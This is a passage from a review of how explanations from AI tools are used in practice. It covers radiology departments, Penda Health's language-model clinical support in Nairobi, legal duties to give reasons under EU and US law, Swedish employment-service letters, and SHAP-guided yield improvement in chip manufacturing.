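Radiologists in all three departments were frustrated that the tools didn't give reasons for their results. A breast radiologist could not see why the tool had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical. Two bone age specialists wondered whether their tool was using the wrist, in which case they might have disagreed with it.

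The AI gave no reasons for its marks, so the lung radiologists checked them by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. One radiologist saw three marks he had not expected, accepted two and rejected the third. Another put a case aside and phoned a technician when the AI's results failed to load. The AI's circle showed the radiologists where to look, as the heatmaps did for the factory workers at Siemens, but not why the AI suspected a nodule there.

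Breast radiologists could also check the areas that a tool marked on mammograms, but that was not enough to make them rely on it. They assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. In their experience, most of the extra marks showed harmless tissue that they had already considered. If an area worried them, they would not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked it.

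The bone age specialists were also under pressure to work quickly and had little to check with. One of them judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She rechecked the same X-ray and book, found nothing new and kept her estimate. An explanation might have helped. Technology that showed which parts of the X-ray had mattered most already existed for this tool and could have settled the question about the wrist, but the hospital had not installed it.

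Published studies reported good results for all three tools, but two departments still mostly set theirs aside. A leader of AI research at the hospital thought explanations were unnecessary as long as users saw that a tool performed well. The lung radiologists seem to have relied on their own experience with the tool. One said that she always went back to it because it occasionally found something real that she had missed.

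Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations "may enable but not guarantee" that professionals make use of an AI's results, since reading them takes time and some willingness to change one's mind. They suggest that it matters whether the tool reduces uncertainty, how much time people have, and how much other evidence they can examine. The three departments differed in more than one of these conditions at once, so the study cannot show which mattered most. Without long-term records of patients' health, it also cannot show whether the breast radiologists were sparing patients needless tests or missing cancers.

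### A long response and a short one

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship but is not a doctor. In February 2024 Penda added a button to its patient records that sends the clinician's notes to a language model.

Clinicians choose among three types of response. The long response contains several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, missing tests and treatment, typically with a short lesson. The short response has at most one paragraph on what to do next, and the third type gives only a treatment plan. None of these is purely an explanation, but the long response has the most background, so clinicians' choices roughly indicate how much reasoning they want.

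Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined logs of 258,106 visits over eight months and spoke to 42 staff. Clinicians' use of the tool rose from 4% of visits to 47% over that period. They chose the short response in 61% of uses, the treatment plan in 23% and the long response in 15%. Penda had created the short response because clinicians found the others too long for a busy clinic.

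Clinicians as a group asked for the long response nearly as often in September (1,731 times) as in June (1,914), although Obong'o and colleagues say clinicians had almost completely abandoned it by the end of the study. Its share of uses fell from 21.6% to 8.6%, mainly because total use more than doubled, and most of that growth came from the short response. These counts leave out visits in which a clinician asked for more than one kind of response, and such visits became more common.

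The interviews help explain this pattern. One clinician usually chose the short response to save time but found the long one better for complex cases and for learning. Eight interviewees valued the tool for learning, although Penda had introduced it mainly to improve decisions about the current patient.

Some clinicians also used the model in place of a colleague, and 13 interviewees said they now spent less time walking from room to room to ask for a second opinion. That may be efficient, but the model has only the clinician's notes and can't examine the patient as a colleague can.

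Seven interviewees remembered being sceptical at first or afraid that the tool would replace them. Obong'o and colleagues attribute the later growth in trust to training, support from colleagues and improvements in usability. Mistakes about local conditions reduced trust. The tool sometimes recommended drugs that were not available in Kenya, and it misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Clinicians could recognise these errors from their own knowledge, without an explanation.

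Robert Korom of Penda told Time that clinicians used the early tool in only about half of visits because they did not always have time to read the text or felt they did not need the help. A shorter text could address the lack of time. The second problem is harder to solve, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask for help. An explanation that people must request will therefore often miss the cases where it could do the most good.

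### What clinicians did with the long response

Clinicians who request a response may not act on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which the clinician had requested the long response and compared the clinician's notes from before and after the request.

Nearly all the responses added something to the clinician's plan for managing the patient, and the reviewers rated 86% of them helpful. Yet the clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of the visits, minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%. In 362 visits, the clinician had written down a potentially harmful plan, received useful advice about it and kept to the plan anyway.

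The reviewers also found 115 responses with potentially harmful recommendations, and clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of these (58%). They acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original notes. Taken at face value, this gives a calibration gap of 22 − 58 = −36 points, which would mean that clinicians were more likely to follow bad advice than good advice.

A less alarming explanation is that most of the harmful responses reviewers had classed as major safety concerns involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Agweyu and colleagues found this when they re-examined those responses.

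Suppose a clinician plans to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic and does so regardless of the model's advice. Her decision counts as following harmful advice if the model recommended the drug, and as ignoring beneficial advice if it recommended against it. A clinician who never changed her plans would therefore count as following all the harmful advice of this kind and none of the beneficial advice, even if she never read any of it.

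Inertia probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since at least one clinician prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic because the model had recommended it. But the comparison is weak evidence that clinicians found the harmful advice more persuasive. To test that, researchers would have to compare good and bad advice that required equally large changes to the clinician's plan.

### Alerts that clinicians had to acknowledge

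In 2025 Penda replaced the button with a system that checks the notes automatically. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow alert. They must acknowledge a red alert, which appears as a pop-up, before continuing, but they can ignore its advice.

The timing of the alerts mattered. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and it was awkward to take it back. Other clinicians wrote up their notes so late that the patient might already have collected the medicine, when even an alert that gave a good reason would be of little use.

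*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the system with 49 who did not, across 39,849 visits. Penda assigned access at random within each clinic. The system also ran invisibly for the clinicians without access, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study was a joint project with OpenAI, which supplied the model and funded the research.

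The main measure of use was the share of visits in which the model's last check was still red. In the first weeks, this share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who had to acknowledge the alerts were hardly more likely to resolve the problems than clinicians who never saw them. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and found their quality generally high.

Penda then began to coach clinicians and sent each of them their rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among colleagues. Penda had also made the system faster, because slow responses had been arriving too late to be useful. The share of red alerts left unresolved fell to about 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at about 40% among the others.

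The alerts already came with reasons before this improvement, so reasons alone were clearly not enough. What caused the improvement is less clear, because coaching, rankings and faster software all came within a few weeks of each other, and some clinicians may have changed their notes to improve their ranking. The measure also can't distinguish a clinician who never read an alert from one who read it carefully and disagreed.

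Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts to avoid some problems before the system pointed them out. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Part of the drop may have come from clinicians learning what to write to keep the check green.

In the main period of the study, independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the system. But the reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down, and clinicians with the system wrote longer notes. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the group with the system and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

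The randomised trial that followed measured patient outcomes more thoroughly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

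Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the system and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from earlier versions of the system, which would make the two groups more alike.

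An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts were rated lower than "mostly safe and appropriate", so at least 634 of the unjustified choices concerned sound advice. Under-reliance was probably a much bigger problem than over-reliance, even though every alert came with a reason.

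The trial says little about the reasons themselves, because they came bundled with the colour and the suggested action.

### Whose decision it is

People may read explanations differently depending on whether they still see the decision as their own. One of the lung radiologists asked how she could trust the machine so much when she was still responsible for the diagnosis. Someone in her position has a motive to look for an explanation, or to check the case herself if there is none.

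In *Algorithmic long-term unemployment risk assessment in use*, Zejnilovic, Lavado and colleagues used several methods to study how employment counsellors regarded and used a tool that assesses the risk of long-term unemployment, especially how far they felt attached to the decision or detached from it. They found that achieving the promised benefits of such tools in a public agency was complicated.

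A detached counsellor might accept the label without reading the six factors, while an attached one might study them and reach the same conclusion, and the logs would be identical. At the job centres, the factors appeared along with the score, so their presence on the screen does not show that a counsellor read them. Penda's button is more informative on this point because clinicians had to ask for a response.

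For *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2023), Haque, Islam and Mikalef asked regular Facebook users about the content the site recommended to them. The users mostly wanted explanations when they came across something unfamiliar or worried about the security of their data. They wanted the explanations to be short and non-technical, and wanted control over how much information they received.

These answers describe an occasional need for explanations. Someone who wants to know why a strange post appeared may not care why the site shows her a friend's holiday photographs. If a service explains every item, people could therefore ignore nearly all of the explanations, even if they sincerely wanted them when they asked.

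### Asking for explanations and leaving them unread

People's opinions of explanations, and of the tools that provide them, are often much more favourable than their behaviour would suggest:

| Setting | What people said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| News readers at Blendle | About three quarters said reasons would be at least somewhat useful | About a tenth of those offered reasons ever looked at one |
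| Penda, first version | 99.5% of the ratings that clinicians gave to responses were positive | Clinicians made no changes after 62% of the long responses reviewed |
| Penda, second version | All 36 clinicians who answered the question said the tool improved care | About 20% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, even after coaching |

Some of the gap comes from who answers. Clinicians rated only 31% of the responses from Penda's first version, and 21 of the 57 clinicians with access to the second did not return the survey. Those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to reply. Clinicians' opinions of a tool can also differ from how they use it. A clinician can honestly say that a tool improves her work if it catches one serious mistake a week, even if she ignores most of its alerts.

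People may say in surveys that they like explanations but seldom use them because explanations are useless and don't change their decisions. Alternatively, explanations may matter rarely, but in the cases where people most need them. Low use would then be sensible, because a busy person shouldn't read a page of reasoning about a simple cold.

The rate at which people open explanations does not show whether the explanations help. Suppose employees make 1,000 decisions and open an explanation in 50 of them. The explanations might be useless, or, if people open them mainly in difficult cases, they might prevent 10 mistakes, which would be a considerable benefit. The opening rate is 5% either way, and the employees might give the same answers in a survey.

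Comparing decisions in which people opened an explanation with those in which they didn't would also be misleading. Suppose that without explanations, people make mistakes in 30% of difficult cases and 5% of easy ones, and that they open explanations only in the difficult ones. If explanations cut the error rate in those cases to 20%, it would still be four times the rate in easy cases. An analyst who didn't know which cases were difficult would conclude that explanations increased errors.

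The evidence from Penda leans towards the second reading. Clinicians said they wanted the long response for complex cases, and demand for it did not fall as use of the short one grew. Korom and colleagues found that the alert system reduced diagnostic errors by 31.5% in visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 16.0% in all visits. But they found no clear relationship between the size of the effect and how serious physicians judged the patient's condition to be. This neither supports the second reading nor rules it out, because a serious condition can be easy to diagnose. All of these are effects of the whole system, not of its reasons alone.

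A third possibility is that people stop reading explanations because they have learned what they needed from them. A clinician who has read ten alerts about missing vital signs may start recording vital signs every time and no longer need the alerts. In that case, falling use would be a sign of success. Penda's data on first checks fit this idea, but the company would have to switch the alerts off for a while to see whether the improvement lasted.

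To separate these readings, an organisation would need to record how difficult each case looked before anyone opened the explanation, what the person decided before and after opening it, and whether the AI was right. It would also need to estimate what would have happened without the explanation, most directly by showing it to only a random half of the people who ask for it, where withholding it is safe. If explanations are useless, the two halves should make equally good decisions. If they help in difficult cases, the half who see them should make better decisions, a difference that an average over all users would hide.

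## Whether explanations meet legal duties in practice

Usage logs are weak evidence of whether an organisation has met its legal duties. A lender may have to give a rejected applicant reasons even if she never reads them, and false reasons may be unlawful even if she is satisfied with them.

Compliance raises three separate questions: whether the organisation gave an explanation, whether the explanation was accurate and specific, and whether the person affected could use it to understand or contest the decision. For example, an organisation may answer every request on time but give reasons that had little to do with the person's case.

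### What the law requires

The main duties in the European Union and the United States cover different decisions:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the organisation must provide | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, an intelligible account of how it used the person's data to reach the result | In force |
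| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk AI systems, with similar effects | On request, the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but the rules on which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Refusals of credit and other adverse credit decisions | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | In force, but the regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in May 2025 |
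| Digital Services Act, Article 17 (EU) | Removal of content, suspension of accounts and similar restrictions | A clear and specific statement of reasons | In force |

#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

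Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that phrase gave people a right to an explanation of their own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

The Court ruled that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, and a complicated model does not excuse the agency from explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a list of SHAP values would not give her.

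If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access in such cases.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so many decisions fall outside it. At the employment service with the six-factor panel, counsellors chose the final label, so the model's rating may not have counted as a solely automated decision. But the CJEU held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore probably can't avoid the duty by having an employee pass on whatever the model recommends.

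#### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (current text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*) partly fills this gap, because it also covers decisions that a person takes on the basis of an AI's output. The article applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone with a claim under the GDPR must use the GDPR instead.

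It is debatable when this right takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the AI Omnibus, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the general date did not change. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it formally applies already.

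But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. A rejected applicant who invoked the article in December 2026 would have to persuade an authority that a system can be high-risk before those rules apply. The later date is safer to plan for, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the same date for systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

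High-risk systems already in use when the rules start come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that introduces a credit model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

People may also not know they have a decision to ask about, because the Act's duty to tell them that a high-risk system is involved has its own grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert. Penalties are also uncertain. Fines will depend mostly on what each member state decides, because Article 86 is not among the provisions whose breach the Act makes punishable by up to 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

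#### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have long had to give applicants reasons for adverse credit decisions. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, summarises the duty. Lenders must give specific reasons that state the principal grounds for the decision and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot write only that the applicant missed the qualifying score, but the regulation's official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

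The American duty is in one respect stricter than the European one about accuracy, but it is looser about whether the applicant understands the reasons. A notice that gives "length of residence" as a reason can satisfy Regulation B if that was one of the main factors in the decision. The applicant learns little from it about whether she has lived at her address for too short a time, or by how much.

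The CFPB had applied these rules to AI in two circulars, one on complex algorithms and one on how to use its sample forms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal may not be final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which publishes the withdrawal notice (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025), points out that the CFPB did not question any document's content.

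The withdrawal removed the regulator's advice but left the Act and Regulation B in place. A lender that cannot explain its model therefore has no more legal protection than before, though it may expect less enforcement. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes changes to other matters, such as liability for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group.

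It is unclear whether the CFPB has since issued new guidance. Liput (2026) reports in a trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, that the bureau published a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026, telling lenders that using complex models doesn't excuse them from giving accurate reasons. The number and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so Liput may have confused the two.

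#### Statements of reasons from online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to issue a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts because they consider something illegal or against their terms. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts the service relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools and how to seek redress. Larger platforms must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission.

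This duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, and the user does not have to ask. In both respects it goes further than the GDPR and the AI Act.

### What customers received when they asked

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had customers ask seven insurers how they had set the customers' premiums. Together, the insurers held 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market. Their answers varied widely. Some listed the factors they used, while others gave examples or described the logic of their pricing. At least three answers probably came too late to meet the GDPR's time limits.

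Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) extended the method to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden in *Explaining automated decision-making*. They again found shortcomings and omissions, and suggested that differences between the language versions of the GDPR could lead companies to read their duties differently. Some versions emphasise that the information must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be significant. The CJEU later held in the Dun & Bradstreet case that these meanings complement one another, so an insurer can't choose the least demanding translation.

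These studies are good evidence that companies disagreed about what counted as an adequate answer. They are weaker evidence that any of them broke the law, because an insurer could argue that a home insurance premium does not affect a customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Both studies also predate the 2025 judgment, and insurers may answer more fully now.

Enforcement cases show individual failures in more detail. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros after the bank automatically rejected a customer's credit card application. The customer had a high income and a good credit score. When he asked why he had been rejected, the bank sent him general information about its scoring process but would not say what had counted against him.

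Dun & Bradstreet gave its customer an answer that looked more specific. It sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that referred the case to the CJEU saw clear signs that this information was wrong. The information suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

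In 2019, an Austrian court found the agency's explanation insufficient. The agency told the customer nothing new, but when she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused because it thought the agency had done enough. A survey that counted answered requests would have recorded this case as a success.

Neither case shows how common such failures are, because customers satisfied with their explanations do not go to court, and authorities usually investigate after a complaint.

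### The Swedish employment service's letters

Auditing a standard letter can uncover faults that affect everyone who receives it. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* examines letters from the Swedish Public Employment Service about Prepare and Match, a programme that gives job seekers training or guidance. The study compares their wording with official reports and information from the agency about how it made the decisions.

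#### How the agency decides

The decision has two stages. A neural network trained on 1.1 million profiles of past job seekers estimates the person's chance of finding work within six months, using 26 variables and local area data. A simple rule then combines this estimate with how long she has been unemployed and places her in one of three categories: too close to the job market for the programme, suitable for the programme, or too far from the job market.

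The agency sets the boundaries between the categories and sometimes moves them, partly to keep enrolment within its budget. Caseworkers are supposed to follow the recommendation in most cases. To overrule a negative one, they must contact a special working group, and some are reluctant to do so because the group rarely allows exceptions.

Software writes the explanation from a template, and the agency tells caseworkers not to change it. A letter states that the agency has used statistics to assess how close the person is to the job market, and lists four factors that contributed most "in your case". LIME, the attribution method described earlier for images, ranks three of them, but the length of unemployment always comes first.

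#### Where the letters go wrong

The phrase "in your case" is misleading because the letter always presents length of unemployment as the most important factor, even for people who have been out of work for a long time. For them, it affects the outcome less than the estimated chance of finding a job.

The other three factors can suggest the opposite of their real effect. For example, a man of 50 who has been unemployed for two weeks might have an estimated 40% chance of finding work, and the rule would place him too near to the job market to need the programme. If his age lowered the estimate from 50% to 40%, LIME would rank age highly because it had a large effect on the model, and the letter would list it among the reasons for the decision. He would conclude that being 50 made him seem more employable, when it made him seem less so.

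The letters also omit the cutoff between acceptance and refusal. If the agency tightens its criteria in March, a woman it would have accepted in February may receive a refusal listing the same four factors that an accepted applicant saw a month earlier. Her circumstances don't explain the difference, and she has no way to find out what does. The phrase "too far away from the job market" describes her situation, but the decision also depends on the agency's budget.

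The recipient learns little from even an accurate factor, because the letter only names it. The letter lists "city of residence" without stating whether the city counted for or against her, or whether moving would make a difference. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* contrasts this with a letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about reduced sickness benefit. That letter stated that the recipient had worked 24 hours a week for more than three months, and that this showed her ability to work had improved. That recipient could object that the hours were wrong or that they did not show an improvement.

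The study analysed the letter template rather than a sample of letters, so it does not report what share were adequate. This approach is useful for checking accuracy, since a fault in the template can affect every recipient. But nobody asked job seekers what they made of the letters, so the study cannot show how well they understood them. The best available hint is that caseworkers who saw similar lists of factors told earlier researchers they sometimes could not work out why someone had been refused.

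People who are refused also have to request a written statement, so those with the most reason to contest a decision must take an extra step to get even this explanation.

### Millions of statements in a public database

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million statements of reasons that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted to the Digital Services Act (DSA) database in its first 100 days, from September 2023. They compared these statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all for X.

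In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but thought the database's format left platforms too much freedom over what to disclose.

The number of statements shows that platforms can give reasons for nearly every decision, but not that the reasons are right. The database does not contain the posts, so a researcher who reads that a platform removed something as hate speech can't tell whether it was hateful. A statement can be complete and consistent with the platform's other reports but still be wrong. Researchers could check a sample if platforms gave them the removed content, but sharing it would raise privacy problems.

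### Whether explanation tools produce compliance

The Swedish agency used software to turn the output of an established attribution method into a letter for every enrolled job seeker. The letters were misleading for several reasons, even though many organisations hope such a system will be enough.

LIME explained only the neural network's estimate, but the decision also depended on the length of unemployment and the agency's boundaries. This problem is likely wherever a model's output is one step in a longer process. For example, a bank may combine a risk score with a minimum income and a regional lending limit. An attribution for the score won't show that the regional limit decided the case.

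LIME can produce different explanations for the same prediction, and attribution methods often disagree about which factors matter most. This is a legal problem for a lender that must state the principal reasons for its decision.

Sometimes even a perfectly accurate calculation leaves the principal reason open. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders that use a points system identify reasons by comparing an applicant with either of two groups: all applicants, or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Take an invented lender with a pass mark of 100 and an applicant who scores 75:

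| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 30 | 5 | 43 | 18 |
| Time at address | 10 | 18 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

The applicant was refused mainly because of her payment history when compared with all applicants, but mainly because of her debt when compared with those who just passed. Both reasons are accurate, but the second is more useful if she wants to qualify next time. SHAP also requires a comparison group, since its values depend on the group used to calculate the average prediction. Someone has to decide which group suits the purpose of the notice, because the software's default may be a poor choice.

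Some improvements do not require a better attribution method. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* proposes a letter that omits the ranked factors but mentions the statistical tool, the three categories and the agency's current enrolment criteria. If the agency simplified its procedure, the letter could also state, for example, that a person's need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the programme is for people between 3 and 7.

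This would tell job seekers how close they were to a different outcome, but not why the model gave them a 4. To explain that, the study recommends replacing the neural network with an interpretable model. The Danish employment service has used a decision tree with five variables. A job seeker could follow each step of such a tree, but she would need to know which answers the agency had recorded for her.

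Explanation tools can supply material for a lawful explanation, but they cannot show that the explanation is lawful. To show that, an organisation has to compare the text it sends with the whole decision process, including any rules and targets outside the model, and check whether the recipient has the facts they need.

### Whether people can contest decisions

An explanation must be short enough to understand, but a person may need much more detail to check whether it is true. The expert appointed by the Vienna court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the values it had assigned to her and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The customer could have used these to check whether the agency had treated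 her like everyone else.

The CJEU preferred a concise explanation of what the agency actually did. This is easier to read, but the customer has to trust that it is accurate. If she is told that she would have passed with a different address, she can't check the claim without access to the model. Authorities and courts can demand more information than she can, so the accuracy of explanations depends largely on whether they do. This may be slow. In her case, the 2019 judgment in her favour was final, yet in 2025 the Vienna court still had to decide what the agency must tell her.

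Appeal rates might seem a good measure of whether explanations help people to contest decisions. They are hard to interpret, because a clear explanation should encourage some people to appeal and persuade others that they have no case. Suppose that an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that every wrongly refused person who appeals wins:

| | Appeals from the 100 wrongly refused | Appeals from the 900 rightly refused | Appeal rate | Appeals that succeed |
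|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague letter | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Clear letter | 40 | 60 | 10% | 40% |

The clear letter leads to four times as many corrected mistakes, although the appeal rate is the same. A rise in the success rate of appeals would be better evidence than the appeal rate, but it might also occur because an agency starts to concede more appeals or because people with weak but valid cases give up. Researchers would have to review a sample of uncontested refusals to measure the effect properly.

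The reasons required by American law are also meant to help people financially. The CFPB's 2023 circular described notices as an educational tool that lets consumers correct mistakes or improve their credit. The closest large experiment is *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), which involved more than 400,000 people with student loans. Some learned by email that they could look up their credit score. A year later, they were less likely to have overdue payments than people who had not received the emails, and their scores were slightly higher. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores.

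This is encouraging evidence that information about credit can change what people do. However, the experiment varied the emails about the score but not the reasons for it, so it does not show whether reasons add anything. The participants were existing borrowers, not people who had just been refused a loan. Someone who learns she was refused because of her debts may have fewer ways to respond than someone who only needed a reminder to pay on time.

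None of these studies randomly varied an explanation and then measured a legal outcome, such as whether the person affected won an appeal or a regulator found the reasons sufficient. The access requests and the letter audit showed what organisations provided, and the credit score experiment measured financial behaviour. The claim that better explanations lead to more successful challenges is plausible but largely untested in the field.

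### Duties that do not depend on better outcomes

Legislators did not need such an experiment to justify these duties. A person on trial is entitled to know the charge, and few people would abolish that right because a study found that it did not change verdicts. Someone who loses a benefit or is refused a loan has a similar claim, though usually a weaker one because less is at stake. Deciding against her without giving a reason treats her as an object to be sorted rather than as someone who can answer back. This argument from dignity holds even if she reads the reason and does nothing.

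A second argument is that people need explanations to use their other rights. The CJEU reasoned that people who do not understand why an automated decision went against them cannot fully use their right to contest it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, applies the same reasoning to the AI Act. BEUC argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise possible breaches of the law and complain to an authority. It also wants organisations to provide explanations without being asked, which would help people who don't know that an AI was involved.

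BEUC may be expecting too much when it hopes that explanations sent to customers could reveal biased data or a lack of human oversight. A company with these problems has little reason to admit them, and one that bought its system may not know how the supplier trained it. An authority with the power to inspect the system is more likely to find such faults. BEUC also argues that the duty to explain deters companies from using unfair criteria, but the paper offers no data to support this.

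The argument from contestability is also partly empirical, because it assumes that an explanation gives people something they can use, and the Swedish letters often did not. The argument from dignity does not rely on this assumption, but it does not justify misleading explanations either. An agency that tells a 50-year-old man that his age made him seem more employable, when it made him seem less so, shows him no more respect than one that tells him nothing.

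Both arguments justify a duty to give true and specific reasons, whether or not those reasons increase trust. An accurate explanation may well reduce trust, for instance when a job seeker learns that she didn't get a place on a programme because the agency had to stay within its budget.

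## Explanations used by engineers to improve a system's performance

An explanation that means little to a job seeker may still help an engineer, who can change the model or the process it describes. It is useful to the engineer if the change it suggests improves the system. A semiconductor factory in Switzerland has tested such changes on real products.

### Tracing faulty chips to two machines

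*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes work with Hitachi ABB, whose transistor chips go through 200 production processes. The company tests the chips only at the end, so when many fail, it is hard to tell which process caused the failures.

The researchers had 3,614 measurements, such as gas pressure and layer thickness, for each of 1,197 batches. They trained a model to predict a batch's yield, the share of its chips that pass the final test. To keep the true figures secret, they put yield on a scale from 0 for the worst batch to 100 for the best. On 240 batches held back from training, the model's predictions were off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the best linear model.

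SHAP then divided each predicted yield among the measurements, and the researchers added up the results for each process:

importance of a process = sum of the average sizes of its measurements' SHAP values

"Size" means the value without its sign. If a measurement has SHAP values of −6, +2, +2 and +2 in four batches, their average is zero, but their average size is 3. Processes with high scores are therefore those where yield varies a lot, and they offer the most room for improvement. Process 25, which implants impurities in the silicon, scored 4.18, and process 166, an etching step, scored 2.30. Another 159 processes scored less than 0.1.

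The engineers could not adjust these measurements directly, but they could choose which machine handled each batch. For each machine, the researchers averaged the process's total SHAP contribution over the batches it had handled. In process 25, one machine averaged +2.40 and the other two −11.42 and −13.40. In process 166, the best of four machines averaged +1.57 and the worst −13.48. The researchers recommended sending this product through the best machine in each process.

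### What the yield figures compare

Hitachi ABB tested the recommendation on a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon slices it cuts into chips. It divided them into four groups of six and treated all the groups identically in the other 198 processes.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
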